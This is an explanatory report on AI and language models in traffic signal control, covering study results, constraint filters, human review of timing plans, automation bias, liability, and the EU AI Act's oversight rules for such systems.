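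One version uses max-pressure control, which multiplies each lane's pressure by a weight that represents how many cars the lane can discharge. Suppose a crash completely blocks the western approach, where 20 cars are waiting, while 12 wait on the northern one. With equal weights and clear roads ahead, the controller gives the green to the western approach, although its cars can't move. If the language model sets the western weight to zero, the northern cars get the green. A weight of 0.5 would work at first, since half of 20 is less than 12, but the blocked approach would get the green again once its queue passed 24.

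Language models made this kind of mistake in the study. In one test with a lane closed for roadworks, a model without past examples gave the closed lane a weight of 0.5. To prevent such mistakes, Wei and colleagues built a small database of past incidents. Each entry describes what happened, how it affected the road's capacity and which settings to change. The system retrieves similar cases and adds them to the prompt, as Mateo does. It then calls a language model again to check the answer, and saves both the answer and the criticism for next time.

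The team simulated an hour of morning traffic at one intersection. The database held three cases of crashes and three of roadworks. This table gives the average delay per vehicle in seconds, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the language model. The second controller, model predictive control, forecasts traffic under different signal timings, chooses the best timing and recalculates at each step.

| Incident | Traffic | Conventional controller | Controller alone | With language model | With model and past cases |
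|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Heavy | Max-pressure | 306 | 263 | 232 |
| Crash | Moderate | Max-pressure | 213 | 192 | 178 |
| Crash | Heavy | Model predictive | 216 | 190 | 185 |
| Crash | Moderate | Model predictive | 198 | 186 | 166 |
| Roadworks | Heavy | Max-pressure | 140 | 139 | 135 |
| Roadworks | Moderate | Max-pressure | 29 | 27 | 26 |
| Roadworks | Heavy | Model predictive | 136 | 137 | 122 |
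| Roadworks | Moderate | Model predictive | 55 | 60 | 49 |

When the language model was given past cases, delay fell by 14 to 24 percent after a crash and by 4 to 10 percent during roadworks. Without them, the model slightly increased delay in two of the eight comparisons.

The baseline controller still assumed the blocked lanes were open. Wei and colleagues didn't compare their system with a police officer, or with a simple rule that sets a blocked lane's weight to zero. Such a rule might provide much of the same benefit. They also assumed that the system receives a correct report of the incident's time, place and type, but getting that report may be the hardest part on a real street.

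The researchers also tested two kinds of incident that weren't in the database. With max-pressure control in heavy traffic, the average ambulance delay fell from 98 seconds to zero. In the other test, elderly pedestrians walked at 0.7 meters per second, about half the simulation's normal speed. In one version of the system, 84 percent of them finished crossing during the green the first time the language model handled the situation, and 99 percent did the second time.

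Wei and colleagues present this improvement as evidence that the system learns from experience. But about one person in six didn't finish crossing in time on the first attempt, which is a good reason not to leave pedestrian times to a language model. At 0.7 meters per second, an 80-foot crossing takes 35 seconds. An engineer could store that time in the signal controller, which would provide it in every cycle.

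Using a language model to check its own answers also has a weakness, because the model may miss the same error twice. The database would then contain a bad answer marked as good. Sabir and colleagues recommend that the check on any safety-critical action not rely solely on the reasoning that produced the action.

### What a constraint filter can guarantee

A constraint filter is ordinary software that checks each proposed action against fixed rules before the signal carries it out. Shi (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction*, puts one between a language model and a simulated signal.

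In Shi's design, a neural network uses the last two minutes of traffic to forecast the next minute. A conventional program scores each phase by its predicted queues, waiting times and lane occupancy, and proposes the highest-scoring one. The language model can accept the proposal or recommend a change, with an explanation. To save time, the system consults it only when queues or waiting times rise sharply or when two phases have nearly equal scores.

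The filter then checks the minimum and maximum green, the yellow time, pedestrian requests and emergency vehicles. Suppose the maximum green is 45 seconds, the signal has been green for 25, and the language model recommends another 30. The filter cuts the extension to 20 seconds. If it can't make a recommendation acceptable, or if the model's answer is in the wrong format, it uses the conventional program's proposal.

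Shi presents traffic improvements as findings in the abstract, but in the results section calls the figures illustrative and says that real simulation results should replace them. The paper is useful as a design but provides no evidence that the language model improves traffic.

A filter's guarantee doesn't depend on how good the language model is. If the rules are right and every command must pass through the filter, the model can't shorten a minimum green or a clearance interval. If the filter has a list of which movements conflict, it can also reject any action that would give two conflicting movements a green at the same time. The signal controller and conflict monitor already provide much of this protection, but a filter can add rules that the cabinet may not have, such as a limit on how much timing can change between cycles. The language model must not be able to edit the filter's rules.

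Like the limits on an adaptive signal, a filter can't stop a series of permitted actions from causing congestion. At the earlier intersection, with 760 vehicles an hour on the main street and 570 on the cross street, a controller limited to greens of 10 to 45 seconds could give the main street 45 seconds and the cross street 10 in every cycle. If each change takes 5 seconds, the cross street's queue grows by about 280 vehicles an hour, yet every action passes the filter. A minimum green doesn't guarantee that the cross street gets a green, because it applies only after the green has started, so engineers also need to set a maximum wait.

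A filter also cannot detect a wrong diagnosis. If a language model confuses the eastern and western approaches after a crash, it may cut green time for the open approach and favor the blocked one without breaking any timing rule. False sensor data from a fault or an attack can also lead to harmful decisions that a filter accepts.

Priorities are outside its scope as well, because a filter can only apply a policy that someone has already turned into a rule.

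### Turning a description into a timing plan

Chat2SPaT uses a language model for clerical work. An engineer describes a timing plan in ordinary language, for instance by listing which movements go together and for how long, and the software turns the description into a complete plan. Wang and colleagues built it to save engineers from repeatedly typing similar settings. Most of the team works for Dahua, a Chinese technology company.

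The language model extracts only the order of the phases, their settings and the cycle length. Ordinary code then calculates when each light changes and warns the engineer if conflicting movements have a green light at the same time or if a walk interval is shorter than 7 seconds.

The team moved some tasks from the model to the code after seeing the model's mistakes. For example, when an engineer asked for a crosswalk on the north side, the model sometimes paired it with northbound traffic, which drives straight across it. The researchers suspected the shared word "north" caused the error. They changed the prompt so that the model writes "default" and the code fills in the correct traffic movement.

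Wang and colleagues tested Chat2SPaT on 306 descriptions in English and Chinese, 26 of which were deliberately invalid. They ran each one three times and counted a plan as correct only if every light had the right color in every second of the cycle. GPT-4o did best overall, with 91.8 percent correct. It scored 94.1 percent in English and 89.5 percent in Chinese, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 86.3 percent in English and 94.6 percent in Chinese. The abstract's claim of more than 94 percent in both languages therefore combines GPT-4o's English score with Qwen's Chinese score.

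At 91.8 percent accuracy, an agency that entered 2,000 plans this way would have about 160 to correct. The built-in checks would catch some of them, but not a plan that gives the main street's green time to the cross street, or a flashing pedestrian interval that is too short for the width of the road. An engineer who knows what plan to expect has a good chance of spotting such errors on the software's diagram. The study didn't measure how often engineers make mistakes when typing plans by hand, so it's unclear whether Chat2SPaT is more accurate than the current method.

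### Grading the evidence

Sabir and colleagues review work published between January 2023 and August 3, 2026, and grade systems by how realistic their tests were. They count several papers about the same system as one.

| Grade | Kind of test | All 42 systems | Signal control and public operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | None, only a concept | 0 | 0 |
| E1 | Offline, on fixed data | 21 | 2 |
| E2 | Simulation that responds to the system | 20 | 2 |
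| E3 | Controlled test in the real world | 1 | 0 |
| E4 | Sustained routine use | 0 | 0 |

The only system in the review with a real-world test drives a car. In the signal control group, language models chose phases in the two simulated systems, and one of the two offline systems answers questions about public transit data rather than controlling signals. The review puts Virtual Traffic Police in a separate planning and simulation group, where no system had a real-world test either.

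A system's realism grade doesn't show how well it performed. None of the 42 systems came with thorough evidence about how it behaves when something goes wrong. In the signal control group, the comparisons also couldn't isolate the language model's contribution.

Sabir and colleagues conclude that established methods should keep authority over signals. They count fixed-time, actuated and max-pressure control as established, as well as reinforcement learning that coordinates several intersections. Including reinforcement learning is debatable, because the review didn't grade the evidence for it. They see language models as better suited to interpreting incidents, suggesting strategies, explaining decisions and helping to configure other controllers. The grading has limits, since a single team did it without independent reviewers and relied on public reports in English.

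The team proposes that future tests compare four versions of a system under the same conditions: the conventional controller alone, the language model alone, both together, and both together with safeguards such as independent monitoring and rollback. Comparing the first and third would show what the language model adds.

A city could begin a street test in shadow mode, in which the software makes decisions from live data and staff record them, but the signal doesn't carry them out. Sabir and colleagues accept this as a real-world test if researchers record the decisions and outcomes systematically. Shadow mode would reveal slow decisions, broken rules and trouble with faulty detectors at no risk to road users. It couldn't measure the software's effect on congestion, because the existing controller would still run the signal.

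## Does human review lead to better signal changes?

Human review improves signal changes if it is quick and the reviewer has information the software lacks. Otherwise it can easily do more harm than good, because a good timing plan has no benefit until someone approves it. Few studies have looked at traffic signal operators, so most of the evidence on how well people check automated advice comes from aviation, medicine, the courts and online experiments.

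### What an engineer can add

*Coping with Unreliable Automation* (Morar, 2018), a doctoral thesis on traffic management, describes a visit to a road control room in Grenoble, France. An automatic obstacle detector there kept raising alarms about a vehicle stopped at the side of the road for scheduled maintenance work. The operators knew why the vehicle was there, but they had no way to tell the system.

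Timing software can lack the same kind of local information. Its data may not show that roadworks start next week, that a school has changed its hours, or that a signal favors buses on purpose, as at some of the Manchester intersections where engineers ignored Google's advice. A city can record much of this, for example by keeping a calendar of roadworks and marking the signals with bus priority, and the software can then use it without anyone approving each plan. Some facts will still be missing because nobody thought to record them. A reviewer who knows the street may notice what is missing, though a consultant working in another city probably wouldn't.

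Supporters of review also point to rare events, when someone has to balance competing priorities and talk to other agencies. Intertraffic, a trade publication, gives the examples of an overturned pig trailer on a main road, a blackout at dozens of intersections, and a match that runs late and sends its crowd into the city center at a bad time. But an engineer who approves a timing plan months earlier can't foresee these events. They are a reason to have an operator on duty who can override the signals, which a city can do whether or not engineers approve each plan.

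In *AI-powered traffic lights trialled*, Mirjalili (2026) recommends such an override and a backup mode that returns signals to fixed timing if the AI fails or is attacked. Mirjalili, a professor of artificial intelligence at Torrens University Australia, cites American researchers who showed at real intersections that an attacker could freeze the lights or change their timing. Requiring human approval would do little to stop an attacker who can bypass that step.

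Engineers can also catch bad data, such as a count that looks too low for five o'clock. Software should do as much of this checking as possible, for example by comparing neighboring detectors or flagging a detector on a busy road that suddenly records no cars. Morar's experiments suggest that people often miss such problems.

### What waiting costs

Suppose the city of 500 signals renews its plans every year, but its engineers have time to review only 10 of the 38 that arrive each week. The backlog grows by 28 a week. After a year, about 1,450 plans are waiting, and a plan that joins the end of the line will wait nearly three years, by which time its traffic counts will be out of date.

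The city could avoid this by sorting the plans. Engineers might read every plan that changes a crossing time or affects a school, and let plans that only move a few seconds between phases go ahead with monitoring. But a few seconds can matter a lot where the queue already backs up to the previous intersection, so the sorting rule would need to account for location as well as the size of the change.

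The old timing also does harm while a new plan awaits review. ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, describes drivers queuing at a red light while nobody crosses the other way. An engineer once approved that timing, but traffic may have changed since. If review is meant to protect the public from bad timings, a city should review the plans it leaves running as well as the new ones.

The delay caused by review is a weaker argument against it where agencies retime their signals only every three years, because a week of review adds less than 1 percent to that wait. The cost of counting traffic and drafting plans causes far more of the delay, and software can reduce both costs even if an engineer reads every plan. The old plan's faults are also familiar, whereas a new plan may have faults nobody has seen yet.

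When signal changes come too fast to approve one by one, engineers can review the limits set on the software instead. This is harder than reviewing a timing plan, which shows what the signal will do, because they have to imagine what the software might do within those limits in unusual conditions. It would help to run the software in a simulator first, with a failed detector or twice the usual side-street traffic, and measure how long people wait.

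### How well do people check automated advice?

Critics of review say that people will approve almost anything. Morar tested this in a simulated task based on ramp meters, the signals that control how quickly cars enter a freeway. A computer suggested raising, lowering or keeping the rate, and participants accepted or challenged it. They had to check that the suggestion fit a graph of the traffic and that all four panels on the screen referred to the same ramp.

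Three operators from the Grenoble control room answered 97 to 100 percent of the trials correctly. Only three of 16 engineering students did as well. When the suggestion fit the graph but the panels showed different ramps, the other 13 students answered only about one in eight trials correctly. They checked the computer's reasoning but not where its data came from. A signal engineer could make the same mistake by approving a plan that uses turning counts from the wrong approach.

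In a second experiment, Morar varied how often the computer was right. When it was right 81 percent of the time, the students' answers were 94 percent correct on average. Accepting every suggestion would have given them 81 percent, so they must have corrected at least two-thirds of the errors. But Morar reports that they tended to accept the more reliable computer's advice even when it was wrong. Filling in a form with the reason for each decision raised the typical decision time from 6 seconds to 9.5 and didn't make the students more accurate. The deployment notes that Miovision requires are useful as a record, but they may not make anyone check a plan more carefully.

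Three operators are too few to show how well operators in general perform. The computer also made errors much more often than a useful product would. In the first experiment, participants had to challenge three out of four suggestions, which would keep most people alert.

In practice, a reviewer may see dozens of good plans before a bad one. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. This finding applies more directly to someone monitoring an adaptive system than to an engineer approving plans, who can read them one at a time and take breaks.

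Bainbridge's warning about skills applies to both jobs. People lose skills they don't use, so an engineer who approves plans for years without designing any will become worse at judging them. She observed that the operators of early automated plants relied on skills they had learned under manual control, which later generations couldn't be expected to have. Her remedies include regular hands-on work and practice on simulators. A traffic department could have each engineer design a few plans a year without the software and compare the results.

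Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found this bias in both experts and beginners. They concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention, as often happens in a small traffic department.

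*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a later review, is more encouraging about experts. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Evidence of bias was much weaker in three studies where experts did realistic work, and the four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks. Engineers who review plans for their own streets are more like those experts than like the online workers. Still, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so a city can't assume its engineers are immune.

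Reviewers also find some mistakes much harder to spot than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The workers caught 82 percent of slips such as confused digits, and about 77 percent of figures that belonged to the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules.

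An engineer who expects a green of 24 seconds can spot a digit mix-up that makes it 42. An error in applying the rules, such as basing a crossing time on too fast a walking speed, is probably harder to spot because the resulting number looks normal. Fixed software checks should catch that kind of error so that a tired reviewer doesn't have to.

In the same experiment, workers who were skeptical of AI were more accurate, but the chance of a bonus didn't affect accuracy. When workers had to enter the right figure after rejecting a wrong one, they rejected fewer suggestions, though their overall accuracy didn't fall. A signal product should therefore let an engineer reject a plan without having to design another immediately.

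### When people reject good advice

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes the broadest argument against relying on review. Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight and compared their assumptions with research, much of it from courts, policing and child welfare. He concludes that people are generally bad at judging when to override an algorithm. For example, police in London greatly overestimated the accuracy of a facial recognition system, and American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Green also warns that oversight can create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm their systems cause.

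Some of his evidence favors human review. In one study he cites, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Signal engineers also have a better chance to learn from their decisions than judges do. A judge who detains someone never finds out what that person would have done if released, whereas an engineer can measure the queue a week after a change and restore the old plan if the queue has grown. But this works only for changes the engineer accepts, because nobody measures the effect of a plan that isn't used.

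People may also reject good advice because they would have solved the problem another way. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, a paper on air traffic control, gives this as a possible reason for rejecting automation, along with not being able to see what the software is doing and why. An engineer might reject a 114-second cycle only because the department has always used 110 seconds.

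Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao (2025), in *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control*, describe a trial on two Chicago bus routes in which software trained by reinforcement learning recommended how long to hold a bus to keep the gaps between buses even. Fixed rules limited the holding time and how late a bus could run. Service improved on both routes, even though some drivers didn't follow the instructions that supervisors passed on. The researchers link this to seniority and to drivers' habit of keeping to the schedule.

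Rodriguez and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation in which the system kept 88 percent of its maximum benefit when every bus had a 50 percent chance of following each instruction. Performance dropped substantially when certain buses never followed instructions. It could also drop on a coordinated road if an engineer always refused to change a particular signal, because the signals on either side would have to be timed around it.

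Reviewers may make better decisions if they can do more than accept or reject a recommendation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, suggests that air traffic controllers should also be able to ask someone else to verify a recommendation, temporarily switch off a particular AI function, or refer a problem to technical support. If a signal plan is based on suspicious counts, the best response may be to send a technician to check the detector.

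A city could also test its reviewers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people from the US Military Academy and the general public identified aircraft before and after seeing advice, some of it deliberately wrong. A traffic department could run a similar test with old timing plans, a few containing known mistakes, on a system not connected to the street. This would show how many mistakes its engineers catch and how many good plans they reject.

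### When is review worth the delay?

A simple model compares what review saves with what it costs. Review pays if

p·r·h·D > (1 − p)·b·T + c

Here p is the share of proposals that are bad, and r is the share of bad proposals that review catches. A bad change does harm h per day for D days, until someone notices and rolls it back. A good change brings a benefit b per day, which the city loses for the T days that review takes. The review itself costs c.

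Suppose one proposal in ten is bad and review catches 70 percent of those. A bad change costs drivers 100 vehicle-hours a day and lasts three days, while a good one saves 50 vehicle-hours a day. The engineer's time is worth 2 vehicle-hours. These numbers are invented, but they show how the result depends on speed:

| Time review takes | Saved per proposal (vehicle-hours) | Cost per proposal (vehicle-hours) |
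|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a day | 21 | 6.5 |
| One day | 21 | 47 |
| One week | 21 | 317 |

Review is worthwhile if it takes less than about 10 hours, including the time the plan waits to be read. The engineer may need only 20 minutes to read it, so a city that wants to keep review can gain more by clearing the backlog than by making each check a little shorter.

Faster review might catch fewer mistakes, though it's unclear how many fewer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes the research on whether time pressure worsens automation bias as inconclusive. In the example, review that takes a tenth of a day is still worthwhile if the engineer catches only 31 percent of bad plans, the rate for the hardest errors in Beck's experiment. Each review then saves 9.3 vehicle-hours. If the engineer approves every plan, review saves nothing and still loses 6.5 vehicle-hours.

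The value of review also depends on how long a bad change stays in effect. If nobody monitors the signal and the change lasts 60 days instead of three, review saves 420 vehicle-hours and is worth a week's wait. Good monitoring and quick rollback make advance approval less valuable, at least for harms that the monitoring can measure.

Boston's experience suggests that engineers may catch fewer than 70 percent of the proposals that would fail to reduce delay. About a third of the changes the city's engineers approved didn't work. If the engineers had caught 70 percent of the bad proposals and accepted all the good ones, more than 60 percent of Google's proposals would have had to be bad to produce that failure rate. It seems more likely that the engineers caught a smaller share, and that these failures are hard to predict before a change is made.

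The model also leaves out good plans that reviewers wrongly reject. If w is the share of good plans they reject and L is the number of days the benefit would have lasted, these rejections add a loss of (1 − p)·w·b·L per proposal. If reviewers reject 1 percent of good plans and each would have helped for a year, the loss is 164 vehicle-hours per proposal, far more than the 21 that review saves. If the city reconsiders its rejections after a month, the loss drops to 13.5, and quick review again has a small net benefit.

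Engineers should be slow to reject a plan just because they doubt it will reduce delay. If the plan is safe and consistent with the city's priorities, they can install it, measure the result and roll it back if it fails. They should be stricter about problems that won't show up in traffic data, such as too little time for children to cross near a school.

### Whose time counts?

Vehicle-hours are a poor measure of some harms. Restoring a signal's old timing after three days doesn't undo any injury the new timing caused. Including injuries in the model would require deciding how many hours of delay equal a broken leg, and the result would depend mostly on that choice. Any change that could make a crossing or a turn less safe should require an engineer's approval, even where the model shows that review adds more delay than it prevents.

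A single total also leaves out fairness. Suppose a new plan saves 600 drivers on the main road 6 seconds each and makes 30 drivers on a side street wait two minutes longer. The gain and the loss are both one vehicle-hour, so the model's total doesn't change, but the 30 drivers would object, especially if they had the longer wait every morning.

Mirjalili's article discusses a trial that the City of Moreton Bay, north of Brisbane, plans to start at one intersection later in 2026. The trial aims to cut unnecessary waiting and improve traffic flow, according to GovTech Review's *City of Moreton Bay to pilot AI-powered traffic signalling* (2026). ACS reports that the authorities also expect the system to give better priority to buses, cyclists and others. Mirjalili argues that the hard part is deciding whose time matters most when these aims conflict. He imagines a school intersection at 8:30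 am, where cars are lining up, a bus full of children is waiting, and students and a cyclist want to cross.

Faster software can't settle who should get spare green time. Suppose the signal has a 90-second cycle and 10 seconds of green to spare. Giving that time to the cars lets ten of them clear the intersection one cycle earlier, which saves 15 vehicle-minutes, or about 22 person-minutes at 1.5 people per car. Giving it to the bus saves only 1.5 vehicle-minutes, but 60 person-minutes if 40 children are on board. Giving it to the students on foot saves no time, but lets the slower ones finish crossing before the light changes.

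A signal program will give priority to the cars if it counts vehicles and to the bus if it counts people. It will give priority to the students only if someone has set it to value a safer or less hurried crossing. A better optimizer would find each of these answers sooner, but the city can't tell from traffic data which one it should want.

The choice also affects future traffic. Mirjalili points out that always giving cars priority may keep more people driving, while treating buses, cyclists and pedestrians better could slowly make a city less dependent on cars. Today's traffic counts partly reflect priorities that engineers chose years ago, so software that keeps optimizing for those counts may reinforce the old priorities without anyone deciding that it should.

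Having an engineer approve each plan doesn't fully solve this problem, because engineers have their own priorities. In an older survey published by CEDR, the organization of Europe's national road directors, 15 traffic control centers said their main concern was throughput. An engineer with that priority might readily approve a software proposal that makes pedestrians wait a long time.

Mirjalili therefore wants cities to decide on public goals before choosing the technology. Safety might come first near a school, buses on a busy route and pedestrians in a shopping area. A council can't debate 500 signals one by one, but it could adopt rules for each type of street. These could set the longest acceptable wait for pedestrians and for people on side streets, and whether the software should count vehicles or people. Engineers would turn the rules into limits and weights and check that each plan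 follows them. Mirjalili also says councils should explain to the public their choices, what data the system collects, how they test it and who is responsible if something goes wrong. If councils published each group's waits before and after a change, residents could see whether the signals follow the rules.

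## Who answers for a signal change, and what does the law require?

People injured in a crash at a signal usually claim against the drivers. They may also claim against the public body that runs the road, the consultant who designed the timing or the company that supplied the software. Most of the law on such claims dates from when people chose the timing, and courts ask whether the person who chose it took reasonable care. Newer AI laws require oversight of the system. Neither body of law generally requires someone to approve every change.

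### Who pays after a crash?

New York's leading case on the subject is *Weiss v. Fote* (1960). People hurt in a collision in Buffalo argued that the city had set too short a clearance interval, the time between one street's green and the other's. A jury agreed, but the state's highest court ruled for the city. Buffalo's Board of Safety had studied the traffic and chosen four seconds, and the court would not let a jury overrule it just because other experts preferred a longer interval. A city could still be liable if it adopted a plan without adequate study, or if the plan had no reasonable basis.

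The court added that a city has a continuing duty to review its plan in light of how it works in practice. The same court applied that duty in *Turturro v. City of New York* (2016), after a speeding driver hit a 12-year-old boy in Brooklyn. Residents had complained about speeding, but the city had studied individual intersections, not whether changes to the road could slow drivers. The court upheld a verdict that made the city 40 percent responsible.

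If an engineer approved a timing plan, the city can show a court the traffic counts, checks and deployment notes behind it. A note that reads "per optimizer" would be poor evidence that anyone studied the plan. Under adaptive signal control, nobody studied the specific green that preceded a crash, so a court would probably look at how the city chose the software, set its limits and monitored it. The city could offer evidence of this work if it had simulated a failed detector before switching the system on, but not if it had accepted the vendor's default limits.

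Diagnostic software can also weaken a city's legal position. If it reports in March that a crossing time is too short, and a car hits a slow pedestrian there in June, the log is proof that the city had been warned. A city that buys such software needs enough staff to read its reports.

In California, approving a signal plan in advance may help a city in court even where it does little for traffic. Under section 830.6 of the state's Government Code, a public body is not liable for an injury caused by the design of public property if an authorized official approved the design beforehand, or if the design follows standards that such an official had approved. There must also be substantial evidence that the approval was reasonable. A timing plan signed by an engineer fits this rule better than a split that software chose ten seconds earlier. A city could argue that the approved limits were the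 standards and the split followed them, but a court would first have to accept that signal timing counts as design.

Engineers on a city's staff rarely pay damages themselves, because public employers usually cover damages arising from work done in good faith. Consultants have less protection, since an injured person can sue them for negligent design. Both can face discipline from the board that licenses them.

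A vendor's share of liability depends on its contract with the city and on product liability law. In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product if the maker puts it on the market after December 9, 2026. A person injured by a defect will not have to prove that the maker was careless. Suppose a program misreads the width of a road and proposes too short a crossing time, and an engineer approves the change. The engineer's mistake doesn't reduce what the vendor owes the victim, although the vendor may try to recover some of the money from the city.

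These rules compensate people for injury and property damage, so a driver who only loses an hour to delay generally has no claim. The drivers on Highway 68's side streets could complain to the agency, but they would have little basis for a lawsuit.

### Is a timing optimizer a safety component?

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Point 2 of Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes "safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic" and several utilities. Whether an optimizer built to shorten queues counts as a safety component depends on a definition that changed this summer.

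The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act from July 27, 2026. A component now qualifies as a safety component if its maker intends it "to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure endangers people or property, whatever its purpose.

Most timing software fails the purpose test because its makers sell it to reduce delay, stops and fuel use. The Omnibus reinforces this with a new paragraph that excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimization, service efficiency or automation. But the next paragraph still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a vendor can't escape the Act just by describing its product as an optimizer.

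Suppose an optimizer goes wrong and tries to give the cross street in the earlier worked example a 10-second green. If the signal controller enforces the 30 seconds that pedestrians need, they can still cross, and drivers on the main street only wait longer. If the optimizer tries to release two conflicting streams of traffic, the controller should block the command, with the conflict monitor as a backup. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) tell readers to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm, so a vendor could reasonably argue that an optimizer limited by these safeguards is not a safety component. That argument would be much weaker for a program that could change the stored crossing time or the length of the yellow.

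The Commission's draft, however, gives as an example of a high-risk system an AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly. It also lists a control system that can give some road users priority over others, because a malfunction could cause head-on collisions, gridlock or blocked ambulances. The risk of collisions is a weak reason where a conflict monitor is working, but the risk to ambulances is a better one, since nothing in the signal cabinet stops a queue from growing until an ambulance can't get through.

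By contrast, the draft excludes an analytics platform that helps optimize traffic flow but does not directly trigger changes that may affect safety. The more useful distinction is whether the software changes the lights itself. The draft also reasons that traffic systems can function without the platform, but that can't be the deciding factor, because an adaptive signal can also return to its stored plans if the software fails. In another example, the European Commission classes software that spots heavy vehicles on weak bridges as a safety component even though the bridges can operate without it.

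On that basis, the systems described earlier would probably fall as follows if a European road authority of the kind the Act covers used them:

| System | Probable treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Google's Green Light | Not high-risk, because engineers enter each change |
| Miovision's Signal Optimizer and Controller Manager | Not high-risk while an engineer must approve each plan |
| Miovision's adaptive system | High-risk |
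| A reinforcement learning controller on the street | High-risk |
| An ordinary actuated signal | Outside the Act, because it isn't an AI system |

The second row is the least certain, because Controller Manager writes plans to the controller. The engineer's approval is the best argument that the software doesn't trigger the change. If Miovision let small changes go ahead without approval, that change of setting could make the product high-risk.

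The AI Act may not cover older adaptive software. Under the Act, an AI system must infer from its input how to generate outputs, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One of the Act's recitals excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people. The makers of SCATS and SCOOT could argue that their software only carries out such rules, whereas a neural network trained in a simulator plainly falls within the definition. Two signals that pose the same danger to a pedestrian could therefore be subject to different legal duties because their programmers used different methods.

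The Commission published its draft on May 19, 2026, two months before the Omnibus took effect, so its examples may change. The accompanying volume, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a company that writes about compliance, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Until then, a city should assume that AI software that directly changes the lights is a safety component.

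### Which cities and which date?

A safety component is high-risk under point 2 only if it is used by a "critical entity", an organization that a member state has designated under a separate directive on the resilience of essential services. In the draft, the European Commission says that for road traffic this entity must be a road authority or an operator of intelligent transport systems. A capital city's traffic department could plausibly be designated, but a small town with 12 signals probably wouldn't be. Without designation, the town could run the same adaptive software without any of the high-risk duties.

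Vendors may not know which customers are covered, because the draft does not require a critical entity to tell them its status. The Commission suggests that an entity can instead write the Act's requirements into its purchasing documents. A town outside the rules could do the same and get much of the same protection by contract.

The Omnibus set two new dates for high-risk duties, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. The duties apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. Road traffic is in Annex III, so its date moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027.

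*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, says that systems already in use are exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly, but that those used by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A city that switches on an adaptive system in November 2027 would therefore have almost three years to comply. If it instead bought a product that first reached the market in January 2028, the duties would apply at once. Cities that want the extra time have a reason to buy early, although the deadline is a poor basis for choosing a product.

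### What human oversight means in the AI Act

Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons during the period in which they are in use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override or reverse what it does, and stop it safely. The article also mentions automation bias. The Omnibus left this article unchanged.

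Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to approve each output of a traffic control system. It requires such approval only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The drafters therefore could have required approval of individual traffic decisions but chose not to. They also made the amount of oversight depend on the system's risk, context and level of autonomy.

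Supervised autonomy could meet this standard, but only if an engineer can see queues and waiting times, recognize a failing detector, and return the signal to its stored plan. Unreviewed action with nobody watching would not meet it, however good the software was.

Staffing may be harder to get right than the software. Article 26 requires the organization using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most of the agencies in the National Academies' survey didn't claim to know their adaptive system very well. A European authority in that position could have all the controls that Article 14 requires but nobody qualified to decide when to use them.

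Makers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act's definition includes a death, serious harm to health, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A traffic jam that clears by evening would be hard to call irreversible, so regulators will probably learn much more from these reports about crashes than about long waits on side streets.

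### What American standards leave to engineers

The United States has no national counterpart to the AI Act's traffic rules, but states must adopt FHWA's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* or an equivalent of their own. The manual uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An agency may depart from a recommendation when engineering judgment supports the change.

Some of the manual's firmest rules on timing concern clearance intervals. Agencies must use engineering practices to set the yellow and red clearance intervals, and the yellow may not vary from cycle to cycle within the same timing plan. An adaptive system that shortened the yellow by half a second whenever the queue grew would violate the manual, even if an engineer had approved it. The manual recommends a yellow of 3 to 6 seconds and a pedestrian crossing time based on a walking speed of 3.5 feet per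 second. It leaves the cycle length, splits and offsets mostly to the engineer.

The manual comes closest to a rule about who decides in its definition of engineering judgment. That judgment must come from an engineer, or from an individual who works under an engineer's supervision and applies "procedures and criteria established by the engineer". Adaptive control resembles the second case, because the software works within limits set by an engineer, but the definition refers to an individual and software isn't one. The sensible reading is that only the engineer exercises judgment, by choosing the system and its limits.

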